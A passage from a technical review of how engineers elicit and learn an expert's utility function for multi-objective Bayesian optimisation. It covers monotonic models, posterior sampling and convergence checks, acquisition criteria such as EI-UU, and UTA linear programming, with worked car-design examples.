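Because g is a sum with one term per objective, an engineer can plot each term as a curve and show it to the expert. With nine outputs there are nine curves, and the expert can check whether the utility of a lower noise level flattens where its curve does without thinking about the other eight outputs. An average of many such functions can be plotted the same way, because it is also a sum with one term per objective.

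Khan and colleagues keep every term between 0 and 1 for the same reason. When the weights add up to 1, each term shows how much its objective contributes to the total score. With weights of 0.25 for the car's weight, 0.5 for force and 0.25 for velocity, car A scores 0.5625 and car C scores 0.6. Compared with car A, car C loses 0.0625 because it is heavier and gains 0.1 because it puts less force on the passenger. An expert who disagrees with the result can see which of these two numbers to dispute.

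*DT-PBO* (2025) similarly argues for interpretable models in Bayesian optimisation with preferences. A Gaussian process is hard to inspect unless it is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, and explanations added afterwards may not match what the model does. The paper cites a study in which users who saw explanations found their preferred solution faster. That benefit depends on an expert who keeps answering questions. When the expert answers only once, interpretability mainly helps them find mistakes in g before the search starts.

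The paper's own alternative is a shallow decision tree. It sorts options by a few thresholds, such as whether a value is above or below 28, and gives every option in the same final group the same utility. The tree was competitive with Gaussian processes on eight benchmark functions. But unlike a sloping curve, which can respond to small differences, it can't rank two options in the same group.

Separate curves have a price too: they can't represent interactions, in which the value of one objective depends on the level of another.

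### What other families can express

The choice of family determines which judgements g can reproduce and how much has to be learned from the comparisons. The table compares the options for nine objectives, assuming that the engineer has reversed signs where necessary so that higher values are always better. For the bounded curves, it also assumes that the expert has supplied the directions and bounds and that pw = 1.

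| Family | What it can express | What it misses | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant rates of exchange | Thresholds, diminishing returns | 9 |
| Chebyshev | A preference for balanced outcomes | Credit for improving any objective but the worst | 9, which add up to 1 |
| Bounded curves, added | Thresholds and a different slope for each objective | Interactions | 27 |
| Monotonic Gaussian process | Smooth increasing functions, with interactions | Utilities that peak at a target value | One utility per compared outcome, plus a few settings |
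| Monotonic neural network | Almost any increasing function | Utilities that peak at a target value | About 2,000 per network |

A linear utility needs few comparisons, but it can make some good compromises impossible to choose. Suppose that three designs score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on two objectives. None dominates another. If the weights add up to 1, the middle design always scores 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. An expert who wants a balanced design can't get it from any linear utility. Ozaki and colleagues give this as their reason for using the Chebyshev utility instead:

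U = min(f₁/w₁, …, f_k/w_k)

The utility function divides each objective's value by its weight and takes the smallest result as the outcome's score, so an objective with a larger weight needs a higher value to reach the same score. With equal weights of 0.5, the middle design scores 0.8 and the other two score 0. Every Pareto-optimal outcome is the best choice under some set of weights.

However, the Chebyshev utility doesn't increase when an objective other than the worst improves. It gives (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) the same score, although the second dominates the first. An augmented version breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of all the scaled objectives. With a multiplier of 0.001, the scores become 0.8016 and 0.8026.

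Bounded curves can also favour balance. Suppose the utility of each objective in the example rises from 0 to 1 as the objective goes from 0 to 0.4, then stays flat. With equal weights, the middle design has a total utility of 1 and the others have 0.5. A statement such as "beyond 0.4 it no longer matters" is therefore enough for a weighted sum to rank the compromise first, which a linear utility can't do.

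Learning the Chebyshev weights doesn't take many answers if the formula is right. With ten objectives, Ozaki and colleagues' program brought the distance between the learned and true weights down to about 0.1 in a few tens of rounds. That is an error of roughly 0.03 per weight, where the average weight is 0.1. Each round had one comparison and one improvement request, both chosen to be informative. Learning from a fixed set of past designs would probably take more answers, because nobody chose those designs to be informative about the weights.

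Between these simple formulas and the most flexible models lie sums of piecewise-linear curves, which linear programming can fit.

### Adding monotonicity to Gaussian processes

A utility function is monotonic if improving an objective never lowers the utility. An ordinary Gaussian process isn't constrained to be monotonic, so when fitted to a few comparisons, it may rise and then fall between two examples, even though the expert has said that higher is better.

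Zintgraf and colleagues reduce the problem by adding invented comparisons. Whenever their program selects an outcome, it adds two comparisons without asking the user: the outcome is better than an imaginary one with the worst value on every objective, and worse than one with the best value on every objective. In simulations with five objectives, these comparisons improved the utility that the program reached. They make the learned function tend to rise as the objectives improve, but it can still dip in places.

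Ozaki and colleagues restrict the slope directly. The slope of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so they can add a non-negative slope at a given point as an observation. At each of a finite set of points, they multiply the likelihood by Φ(slope/ν) with ν = 10⁻⁶, which is close to 1 for a positive slope and close to 0 for a negative one. The function could still decrease between these points. They also expect a model this flexible to need more comparisons than the Chebyshev formula.

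*Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (Moss, Astfalck and colleagues, May 2026) describes a more general method. It draws functions from a Gaussian process by starting with random noise and transforming it in about 1,000 small steps, each of which also moves the values towards functions that satisfy a stated condition. For monotonicity on a grid, the condition is that each value is at least as high as the one before it. The program only needs to score how well a function meets the condition, so the same method could handle bounds or other statements without a new derivation. The researchers also used sentences as conditions, with a language model scoring the functions. They tried this on share prices and rainfall, not on utility functions, but it suggests a way to use an expert's remarks that don't fit a formula. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows with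 the cube of the number of points.

### Monotonic neural networks

Wang and colleagues make a neural network monotonic by keeping all of its weights positive. The program learns unrestricted numbers and uses their exponentials as the weights. The network's output then rises with every objective, provided that each unit's output rises with its input. Joseph Sill showed in 1997 that monotonic networks can approximate any bounded increasing function with bounded slopes as closely as desired.

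The model consists of eight networks with three layers each, trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The networks tend to disagree where the comparisons leave g undetermined. Monotonicity is not fully guaranteed, because the networks use the Swish activation function, which decreases slightly as its input rises towards about −1.3. A strictly increasing activation function would guarantee it, and one such function, the sigmoid, performed almost as well in the paper's tests.

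With nine objectives, each network has about 2,000 parameters, yet the researchers trained it on as few as 20 comparisons. After 10 comparisons on the smaller problems and 20 on the larger ones, the eight networks together predicted 86% to 96% of new pairs correctly across the six problems, while an ordinary Gaussian process predicted 82% to 92%. The networks were more accurate on every problem. The largest difference was on the nine-objective car cab design, where they scored 96% and the Gaussian process scored 84%. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons a family needs. Training the networks took 3 to 6 seconds, compared with less than half a second for the Gaussian process.

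Those figures compare two complete models, so they don't show how much monotonicity contributed. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time and running the whole optimisation 20 times. The chosen designs were worse without the positive weights, and also worse with a single network instead of eight. But even without the monotonicity restriction, the eight networks beat the ordinary Gaussian process, so monotonicity doesn't explain all of their advantage.

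Moss and colleagues ran the converse experiment on the same six problems, adding monotonicity to the standard Gaussian process for preferences. This improved the results on every problem and often brought them level with the networks. The experiment also changed other details, such as choosing the next design from a list of candidates instead of following gradients, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, monotonicity helped two very different models across the two studies, so the knowledge itself is a likely cause of the improvement.

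Monotonicity helped most clearly when the answers were poor. In a vehicle safety problem whose utilities span only about 0.6, Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the comparisons, which made the answers almost random. The ordinary Gaussian process deteriorated badly, while the monotonic networks still found reasonable designs. This problem may make the method look better than it is, because the best design lies in a corner of the search range, where Bayesian optimisation tends to sample anyway.

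These optimisation runs show that monotonicity helps a model learn more from each answer. But they all collected a new comparison in every round, so they don't measure how many past designs an expert would need to rank beforehand. The linear model did slightly better than the networks on the one problem where the true utility was linear. A model family that is too flexible uses the data less efficiently, although in these tests the resulting loss in performance was small compared with the loss from using a linear model for a curved utility.

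### When a statement is false

Comparisons can't correct a wrong restriction on the utility function, though they can correct a wrong estimate. Suppose the expert mistakenly says that lower is better for some output. If the engineer fixes m = −1, no number of comparisons can change it. If the program instead treats m = −1 as 95% probable, the initial odds are 19 to 1 in its favour, and contrary evidence can reverse them. Five independent answers that are each twice as likely under m = 1 would change the odds to 32 to 19 in favour of m = 1.

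In one experiment, Zintgraf and colleagues gave the Gaussian process both the invented comparisons and a starting assumption that the utility was linear with equal weights. The assumption was only roughly right for their simulated users. It helped at first, when the program had little other information, but a program that kept it throughout eventually did worse than one that never had it. The researchers got the best results by dropping the assumption after five questions and keeping the invented comparisons, which were true for every simulated user.

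The choice of formula can also impose a false restriction. When the simulated expert's true utility was a Chebyshev function, Ozaki and colleagues' Chebyshev model usually did about as well as a search that knew the true weights. When the true utility was instead a sum of S-shaped curves, the Chebyshev model did no better than the more flexible monotonic Gaussian process on two benchmark problems and worse on three others, even though the Gaussian process has more to learn.

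When the expert is unsure about a bound, the engineer should choose the wider one, because a bound that is too wide takes some extra comparisons to correct, while one that is too narrow causes an error that more comparisons can't remove. Suppose an expert says that forces below 3.6 kilonewtons are all equally good, when in fact they would still prefer 3.1. The surrogate gives both forces the maximum utility, so it will choose a car with 3.6 over one with 3.1 to save a tenth of a unit of weight. If the engineer instead enters a lower bound of 3 and the expert really is indifferent below 3.6, the program can still learn this. With an upper bound of 5 and b = 1, it only has to find d = 0.7.

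A direction can also be wrong because the expert prefers a value in the middle, as with the stiffness of a car's front. No single monotonic term can describe this preference. If the engineer knows the target value, they can replace the measurement with its distance from the target, for which lower is better. If they don't, they can use two terms for the same measurement. One rises up to the target and then stays flat, and the other stays flat up to the target and then falls. Their sum is highest at the target, and the program can learn the target's position from the comparisons.

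A conflict between the statements and the data can also disrupt the calculation. Moss and colleagues warn that their samples may become unreliable if functions that meet the condition are extremely unlikely under the Gaussian process. They also fit the Gaussian process's settings before adding the condition, which makes such a conflict harder to avoid.

In their benchmark tests, Khan and colleagues took the directions and bounds from the simulated expert's true utility, so the rough knowledge was always correct and the tests don't measure the damage from false statements. Real experts will sometimes be wrong, and the engineer can use the ranking of past designs as a simple check. If the expert ranked a design above another that is at least as good on every objective and better on one, either the ranking contains a mistake, a stated direction is wrong, or the expert cares about something that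 nobody measured. A computer can find such pairs in almost no time, and the engineer can ask about them before the session ends.

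## Keeping many plausible utilities while optimising

Even a well-chosen function family contains many functions that fit the expert's answers. The ranking of the three cars, for example, fits any ratio of force to weight above 1.25. A program that picks one of these functions and optimises it ignores the uncertainty about which one is correct. It can instead keep a large sample of plausible functions and use all of them to guide the search.

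### Prior times likelihood

Let θ stand for all the numbers that the program has to learn, such as the weights and the positions of the slopes. The posterior gives each θ a probability in proportion to

p(θ | answers) ∝ p(θ) × P(answer 1 | θ) × P(answer 2 | θ) × …

The first factor, the prior, is the probability of θ before any comparison. The others are the logistic or probit probabilities that make up the likelihood. Suppose the engineer considers only three sets of coefficients for the cars, (2, 4, 2), (4, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 0), and gives them equal prior probabilities. Their likelihoods were 0.238, 0.119 and 0.151. Dividing each by the total of 0.508 gives posterior probabilities of 47%, 23% and 30%. After three comparisons, (4, 2, 2) still has almost a quarter of the probability, even though it contradicts the expert's answer by ranking A above C.

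Khan and colleagues' formula contains only the likelihoods and leaves the prior implicit. But the prior can't be flat over all positive weights. If some g reproduces every answer, its likelihood stays close to 1 as the weights grow, so the total probability would be infinite. The engineer has to limit the weights or make very large ones improbable.

### Drawing samples with a Markov chain

With only three candidates, a program can calculate the probability of each. But nine bounded curves have 27 unknown numbers, and trying ten values of each would mean 10²⁷ combinations. The program therefore samples settings of θ from the posterior, so probable settings appear often and improbable ones rarely.

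A Markov chain produces such a sample one step at a time. In the simplest version, the program proposes a small random change to the current θ. If the new setting has a higher posterior probability, the chain moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new setting's posterior probability divided by the current one's. A proposed move from the coefficients (2, 4, 2), with probability 0.238, to (4, 2, 2), with probability 0.119, would be accepted half the time. In the long run, the chain spends twice as much time at the first setting as at the second. Because the program uses only the ratio, it never has to add up the probabilities of all possible settings.

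Small random steps explore the settings slowly because the chain often turns back. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes longer moves by simulating a ball that rolls over a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps using the slope of the landscape, and proposes the end point as the next sample. An acceptance test like the one above corrects for errors in the simulated path. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) reports that the computation needed for an independent sample grows roughly as D^(5/4) for D unknown numbers, compared with D² for random steps. Going from 9 unknowns to 27 therefore multiplies the computation by about 4 instead of 9.

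The engineer would still have to choose how long the ball rolls. If the path is too short, the chain behaves like a random walk again, and if it is too long, the ball loops back and wastes computation. Hoffman and Gelman's No-U-Turn Sampler, which Khan and colleagues use, sets the length automatically. It extends the path by one step, then two, then four, going forwards or backwards in time at random. It stops when the two ends of the path, or of certain stretches within it, begin to move towards each other. It then picks the next sample from the points along the path, using a rule that keeps the long-run proportions correct.

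The method needs slopes, so it suits continuous numbers such as b, d and the weights. A direction m has no slope because it can only be 1 or −1. If the expert hasn't supplied m, the program has to handle it separately, for instance by alternating these moves with proposals to flip its sign.

### What the convergence check measures

Consecutive samples resemble each other, and the first ones depend on where the chain started. The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them. For each unknown number, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains, the potential scale reduction factor is

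R̂ = √(1 + V/W)

If all chains have settled on the same distribution, their averages agree and R̂ is close to 1. Khan and colleagues ran four chains until R̂ fell below 1.1 or the program had drawn a million samples, and kept 20,000 at random. At an R̂ of 1.1, the standard deviation of the chains' averages can still be 46% of the standard deviation within a chain. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) found that R̂ can dip below 1.1 well before the chains converge. They recommend a limit of 1.01, which reduces the 46% to 14%.

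The traditional R̂ also misses some differences between chains. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with a third of the variance of the others, and R̂ stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their revised, rank-based version detects the problem. They also recommend an effective sample size of at least 400, so that the correlated samples carry at least as much information as 400 independent ones. For a utility between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 400 independent samples is at most 0.025. With 20,000 independent samples it would be at most 0.0035, but 20,000 correlated samples may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

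No version of the R̂ check proves that the sample is right. As the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out, R̂ compares the chains with each other without using the target distribution. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives an example in which R̂ approached 1 even though every chain had explored the same one of several separate regions. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves, for one class of samplers, that an inaccurate simulation can have a substantial probability of passing checks based only on the output.

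A learned utility can easily have such separate regions. If the comparisons are consistent with both a rising and a falling curve for some output, four chains that all start with a rising curve may never reach the falling one. The engineer can guard against this by starting some chains with each curve.

Weighted curves may also make the posterior hard to sample. When an objective's weight is close to zero, b and d hardly affect the utility and can take almost any value, but when the weight is large, the comparisons restrict them tightly. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) describes posteriors that are wide in one place and narrow in another. No single step size suits both parts, and a chain that never leaves the wide part can look as if it has converged.

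### Best fit, average parameters or average utility

Once the samples exist, the optimiser needs a number to maximise. Khan and colleagues compare three:

- **Best fit:** g(f(x); θ_best), where θ_best has the highest likelihood.
- **Average parameters:** g(f(x); θ̄), where θ̄ is the average of all sampled settings.
- **Average utility:** the average of g(f(x); θ) over all the samples.

If g is linear in θ, as a plain weighted sum is, using the average parameters gives the same result as averaging the utility. The results differ when the utility has thresholds. Suppose a single objective has the utility u = min(1, y/d), which rises to 1 at y = d and then stays flat, and the comparisons leave two equally likely values of d, 0.2 and 0.8.

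| y | u if d = 0.2 | u if d = 0.8 | Average utility | u at the average, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.8125 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At y = 0.4, the average utility is 0.75 and the average parameter gives 0.8. The difference is small, but the curves stop rising at different points. With d = 0.5, an optimiser gains nothing by raising y beyond 0.5, so it would give up everything above that for a tiny gain in another objective. If the expert's real d is 0.8, stopping at 0.5 loses 0.375 of this objective's utility. The average utility keeps rising until y = 0.8, though more slowly after 0.2, because there is still an even chance that the expert values the increase. The best fit doesn't help, because both values fit equally well and the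 program would have to pick one arbitrarily.

The average parameter in this example, d = 0.5, also has a more basic flaw: the posterior gives it zero probability. Averaging parameters can produce a setting that contradicts the comparisons even though every sample agrees with them. When Khan and colleagues fitted bounded curves to randomly chosen examples, the average utility always ranked designs at least as well as the average parameters did.

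Maximising the average utility is the right rule for an engineer who has to deliver one design and wants the highest expected utility. A more cautious engineer could maximise the worst-case utility. Either way, the result depends on the posterior being roughly right, and the posterior can concentrate on a wrong utility function if the assumed family doesn't contain the expert's real one.

### Putting the samples on a common scale

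Multiplying one sampled utility by ten doesn't change how it ranks designs, but it changes the average over samples. Take two of the samples for the cars, with coefficients (2, 4, 2) and (4, 2, 2). The first gives car A a utility of 4.5 and car C 4.8, and the second gives them 5.0 and 4.4, so A has the higher average, 4.75 to 4.6. If the first sample had been (20, 40, 20), it would still have ranked C above A, with utilities of 48 and 45, but C would have had the higher average, 26.2 to 25.

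Such large coefficients appear in the sample when the expert's answers are consistent. They indicate that the expert rarely errs, not that the expert cares more about the outcome. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions that average over uncertain utility functions in this way are sensitive to how one represents those functions.

The usual remedy is to rescale each sample before averaging. Khan and colleagues divide the weights by their sum, which turns both (2, 4, 2) and (20, 40, 20) into (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). They do this when the expert has supplied the directions and bounds, but not in the version that learns the directions. In that version, samples with large weights count for more, which may explain part of the difference between the two versions.

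After dividing by the sum, a sample in which some curve never reaches 1 still has a narrower range than the others. A stricter method sets the utility of the worst possible outcome to 0 and the best to 1 in every sample. This still assumes that the step from worst to best matters equally whichever sample is true. Pairwise comparisons can't confirm that assumption, but the average has no clear meaning without some such convention.

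### Choosing the next design

Khan and colleagues use the samples in the simplest way. For each evaluated design, the program averages the utility of the outcome over the samples, and any existing Bayesian optimisation software can then fit one Gaussian process to these averages. But because the Gaussian process is fitted only to the final scores, it can't distinguish a light car with a high force from a heavy car with a low one if both score 0.6.

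Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, model the outcomes f(x) instead and apply the sampled utilities to the predictions. They assume that the expert will choose the best design at the end from all those evaluated. If θ is the true setting, the expert's utility after n evaluations is

U*(θ) = the largest of g(f(x₁); θ), …, g(f(xₙ); θ)

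The next design should raise this number as much as possible on average. Expected improvement under utility uncertainty, or EI-UU, is

EI-UU(x) = E[max(0, g(f(x); θ) − U*(θ))]

The average covers both the uncertain outcome f(x) and the uncertain θ. The best design so far can depend on θ, so a new design adds to the average if it would have higher utility than every existing design under at least one plausible θ.

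The formula has no closed form for most utilities, so the program estimates it by simulation:

1. Draw a θ from the posterior.
2. Draw an outcome for x from the Gaussian process: the predicted mean plus random noise that reflects the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Compute the utility of this outcome under θ and subtract U*(θ), counting negative results as zero.
4. Repeat many times and average.

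Astudillo and Frazier also derive the slope of the expected improvement with respect to x, so the program can follow that slope towards better designs from several starting points instead of testing designs at random. If the utility is a weighted sum, an exact formula accounts for the outcome's uncertainty, so only θ needs sampling.

An example shows what this criterion favours. Let the utility be θy₁ + (1 − θ)y₂, where θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2 and higher values are better. The program has already evaluated designs P and Q and can evaluate R or S next. For simplicity, the outcomes of R and S are known in advance.

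| Design | Outcome | Utility if θ = 0.8 | Utility if θ = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, evaluated | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Q, evaluated | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| R, candidate | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| S, candidate | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

R has the highest average utility, but its EI-UU is zero because an expert with θ = 0.8 would choose P over it, and one with θ = 0.2 already has Q, which is just as good. S improves on Q by 0.10 for the expert with θ = 0.2, so its EI-UU is 0.05. If the predicted utilities of R and S both had a standard deviation of 0.1, their EI-UU values would be about 0.02 and 0.05, and S would still rank first.

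Lin and colleagues extended the criterion to batches, for engineers who can run several experiments at once. The program scores q designs together by the improvement that the best of them would bring:

E[max(0, best utility in the new batch − best utility so far)]

Two nearly identical designs together score hardly higher than one alone, so a batch tends to include designs that suit different plausible utilities. In this version, Lin and colleagues also allow for noisy measurements by treating the outcomes of past designs as uncertain. In their simulations, each batch had 8 or 16 designs.

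Astudillo and Frazier's second criterion is a form of Thompson sampling. The program draws one θ and one complete function f from their posteriors, and evaluates the design that would be best if both were true. It never compares the utilities of different samples, so their scales don't affect the choice.

### What the experiments compared

Astudillo and Frazier argue against optimising a single estimated utility, but they didn't test a method that does this. They compared their criteria with random search, with ParEGO (a multi-objective method that weights the objectives differently at each step), and with versions of their own criteria that learned nothing from the expert. They argue this with a thought experiment about a cancer patient whose preferences are close to one of several known utility functions. Offering the patient the best treatment under each function guarantees a nearly ideal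 choice, which optimising one estimate does not.

The tests covered three artificial problems, the settings of a trading strategy, and the locations of three ambulance bases, with 50 to 100 repetitions each. EI-UU clearly beat random search and ParEGO on all five problems, and beat Thompson sampling on all except one with four objectives. Learning from comparisons helped EI-UU on four problems. This shows that the optimiser benefits from a more precise posterior, but not how much worse it would have done with a single estimate of the utility.

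On the ambulance problem, the comparisons brought no benefit. The objectives were the numbers of calls that an ambulance answered within 5 minutes, within 5 to 10 minutes and so on. The prior already included the rule that faster responses count at least as much as slower ones. The researchers found a small group of designs that scored well for a wide range of the weights this rule allows. In a case like this, an engineer could skip the comparisons and rely on an expert's rough statement of preferences.

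These conditions were favourable because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the program drew the true utility from the same prior it used for learning. The expert also answered a new question before each evaluation, whereas offline elicitation has to rely on the first batch. The criterion doesn't require the later questions. An earlier version, in Astudillo and Frazier's *Multi-Attribute Bayesian Optimization under Utility Uncertainty*, used none, but it handled only linear utilities.

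### Searching only part of the Pareto front

A search with sampled utilities concentrates on designs that are best under at least one of them. Suppose the front for two objectives is a quarter circle and the utility is a weighted sum. If the posterior places the first weight between 0.6 and 0.7, the best design lies on an arc covering about 12% of the front. With five objectives there are four independent trade-offs. If the comparisons narrowed each to 12% of its range, about 0.02% of the front would remain.

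EI-UU saves fewer evaluations when the comparisons are uninformative. If the posterior is almost as wide as the prior, it has to look for good designs along almost the whole front. It still works, but it needs about as many evaluations as a search for the whole front.

### When the search prefers a dominated design

Maximising a utility doesn't guarantee a Pareto-optimal result. A flexible surrogate, such as an unrestricted Gaussian process, can slope the wrong way between examples and rank a dominated design first. A surrogate that never slopes the wrong way but has flat parts can still give two designs the same score when one dominates the other. Averaging the sampled utilities leaves fewer such ties than using a single function, because the average rises wherever any sample does. Even with a perfect utility, a search with a limited budget may stop at a design that is dominated by a nearby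 one it hasn't evaluated.

Ip and colleagues focus mainly on the last case. Their method, PUB-MOBO, adds a local search to each round. The program first asks the expert for a comparison and evaluates the design with the highest expected improvement. Then, without consulting the expert, it moves from that design towards the front by looking for small changes that improve all objectives at once.

To find such a change, the program takes the slope of each objective with respect to the design parameters and combines the slopes with non-negative weights α that sum to 1. It chooses the weights that make the combined slope as short as possible:

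minimise ‖α₁∇f₁ + … + α_k∇f_k‖²

If lower values are better and the result isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction improves every objective. For example, slopes of (1, 0) and (0, 1) combine to (0.5, 0.5), and reducing both parameters lowers both objectives. Slopes of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel, so any small step that improves one objective makes the other worse. The result is zero for any design on the front, but also for some designs off it.

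The true slopes are unknown, so the program estimates them from its Gaussian processes. Ip and colleagues found that these estimates are often poor, even near designs that the program has already evaluated. After each step, their method therefore evaluates the new design and another chosen to make the slope estimates more certain. Each round of local search has up to ten steps, so it can use 20 of the 100 evaluations allowed in their artificial tests.

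On three artificial and three engineering problems, including the car side impact, PUB-MOBO came closer to both the front and the best utility than the same method without the local search. The local search helped little when it used the estimated slopes without any extra evaluations. Evaluating only the designs along the path was enough on most of the artificial problems but not on the engineering ones.

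The simulated experts made the local search look as useful as possible. Ip and colleagues built their test utility from products of S-shaped curves, one factor per objective, so improving any objective raises the utility, and so did every step that improved all of them. A real expert who wants a car front of medium stiffness would disagree with some of these steps if stiffness were an objective.

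In PUB-MOBO, the expert answers questions throughout the search, but the local search uses only the objectives, so it could be run unchanged after an offline search. Another safeguard is to discard every evaluated design that another evaluated design dominates, which needs no further evaluations but can't find better designs that haven't been evaluated.

### One design or a short menu

If the expert won't see the results, the program has to return a single design. In part of their tests, Lin and colleagues choose the design with the highest average utility, given everything the models have learned. In the example with two values of θ, that design is R, with an average of 0.60.

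A menu is useful because the expert can choose from it. An expert offered P and S picks P if θ = 0.8 and S if θ = 0.2, for an average utility of 0.72. The average would be 0.67 for P and R, and 0.65 for R and S. The best pair leaves out R, even though R is the best single design. A program that ranks the designs by average utility and shows the top two would offer R and S, the worst of these three menus. It should instead look for the menu that gives the highest average utility when the expert picks the best design from it for each θ.

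This also makes EI-UU less suitable when the expert will not make the final choice that it assumes. R scored zero under EI-UU. An engineer who needs one design should direct the search at the average utility, as Khan and colleagues do.

Astudillo and Frazier's program returns every evaluated design that no other evaluated design dominates, which can be a long list. Lin and colleagues show the expert all evaluated outcomes and suggest using the learned utility to sort them first. A menu of three to five designs would take even less of the expert's time. Since Khan and colleagues want a human to check the final design anyway, choosing among a few would add little work, and it would let the expert correct some errors in the learned utility, as long as the menu contains a design the expert likes.

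### From a stated preference to a design

The methods above run a new search for each new product. The October 2026 paper by Yao and colleagues describes a model that skips the search. An engineer gives it ten designs with their measured outcomes and receives a small neural network that turns any stated preference directly into a design.

A "preference" here is a list of weights λ that sum to 1, not a utility learned from comparisons. The best design for these weights has the smallest value of

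max over j of λⱼ(fⱼ(x) − fⱼ*)

where fⱼ* is the lowest attainable value of objective j. The design is thus the one whose largest weighted shortfall is as small as possible.

The researchers trained a larger network, a transformer, on artificial problems drawn from Gaussian processes. For each problem, the transformer took a few evaluated designs as input and produced the weights of the small network. The training program scored the designs that the small network proposed and adjusted the transformer accordingly, so it didn't need the correct answers. Because the best design can change sharply when the weights change slightly, the small network outputs a probability distribution over designs. The most successful version returns the average of that distribution.

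This version was tested on ten problems, with three ways of choosing the ten initial designs for each. Across these 30 tests, it had the best average rank of seven methods, 2.73, and came first in 15. The best competing method had an average rank of 3.63. Building the small network took a single pass through the transformer, which was orders of magnitude faster than training a model for each problem. Most of the test problems had few parameters. A competing method did better on a problem with more objectives than the training had covered.

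Yao and colleagues don't learn preferences, but their model could make a learned posterior faster to use. If the surrogate utility has the Chebyshev form, a program could draw several sets of weights from the posterior, use the model to turn each into a design almost instantly, and evaluate the resulting designs as a set of options. But the model accepts only weights, so it can't represent the thresholds and slopes of bounded curves. It also works from ten observations without further evaluations, so the engineer would have to test each proposed design before relying on it.

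## Working with every utility function that fits the answers

An engineer who doesn't want to assume a prior or an error rate can avoid probabilities by writing each comparison and rough statement as an inequality and keeping every utility function that satisfies them all. Unlike a posterior, this set doesn't indicate which functions are more plausible. In the car example, the expert's answers require a ratio of force to weight above 1.25, so 1.26 and 100 are both allowed, but 1.24 is not.

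### The UTA linear program

The UTA method of Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos does this for sums of curves. The analyst divides each objective's range into intervals and draws the curve as a straight line within each one. The unknowns are the steps Δ, the rises in utility across the intervals. Suppose the force on the passenger ranges from 5 kilonewtons (worst) to 3 (best), with a breakpoint at 4. A force of 3.6 lies 40% of the way through the second interval, so its utility is Δ₁ + 0.4Δ₂. The total utility U of a design is therefore a sum of unknown steps multiplied by known numbers, the form linear programming needs.

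Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Disaggregation*, set out a common variant called UTASTAR. For each compared design a, it adds two error variables, s⁺(a) and s⁻(a), which raise or lower the design's score. The program minimises the sum of all the errors, subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Every step Δ ≥ 0 |
| Normalisation | The worst value of each objective has utility 0, and all the steps add up to 1 |
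| a preferred to b | U(a) + s⁺(a) − s⁻(a) ≥ U(b) + s⁺(b) − s⁻(b) + δ |
| a equal to b | U(a) + s⁺(a) − s⁻(a) = U(b) + s⁺(b) − s⁻(b) |
| Errors | s⁺(a) ≥ 0 and s⁻(a) ≥ 0 |

The small positive number δ separates a preference from a tie, so UTA can use the ties that the logistic likelihood has to drop. A ranking of 50 designs needs only 49 comparison constraints, one for each pair of neighbours, because the other 1,176 follow from them.

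### What an infeasible program reveals

Without the error variables, the program may have no solution. Suppose the expert prefers C (30, 3.6, 12) to A (25, 4.0, 12), but would choose the lighter car if the pillar's velocity were 10 in both cases. The velocity is the same within each comparison, so its utility cancels. The heavier car with less force would then have to be worth both more and less than the lighter one, which is impossible for any sum of curves. The expert may have made a mistake, or they may care less about force when the pillar moves slowly, in which case the additive form can't represent their correct answers.

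The expert can help decide between these explanations, but only if they know which answers conflict. Kadziński, Badura and Figueira (2019), in *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, find the conflicting answers by eliminating one unknown at a time. Their program combines every lower bound on the unknown with every upper bound. For example, w ≥ 0.5 and w ≤ 0.4 combine to 0.5 ≤ 0.4, a contradiction. The program records where each new inequality came from, so it can trace a contradiction back to the original answers. The number of inequalities can grow quickly, since ten lower and ten upper bounds give 100 combinations.

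The answers may also contradict each other because two experts gave them. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) proves that a finite number of questions is enough to recover both experts' functions, even if nobody records who gave which answer. To answer these questions, the experts must name outcomes they find equally good, which is harder than choosing the better of two.

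With the error variables, the program always has a solution, and a total error above zero indicates the conflict. The errors apply to designs rather than comparisons, so if the expert misplaced one design in a ranking of fifty, one change to that design's score can repair all 49 of its comparisons.

### Choosing one function from many

Even when the total error is zero, many functions usually fit equally well. UTASTAR averages some of them. For each objective, the program finds the best-fitting functions that give that objective the largest and smallest possible weights, which takes 18 linear programs for nine objectives. Unlike an average of thresholds, an average of steps can't contradict the comparisons, because every constraint is linear in the steps.

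Brunelli and colleagues also propose collecting more information with each answer. The expert picks the best and the worst reference design, then rates how strongly they prefer the best to each of the others, and each of the others to the worst. For ten designs, the expert gives 17 ratings. A consistency check shows which ratings the expert should revise before the program fits a function.

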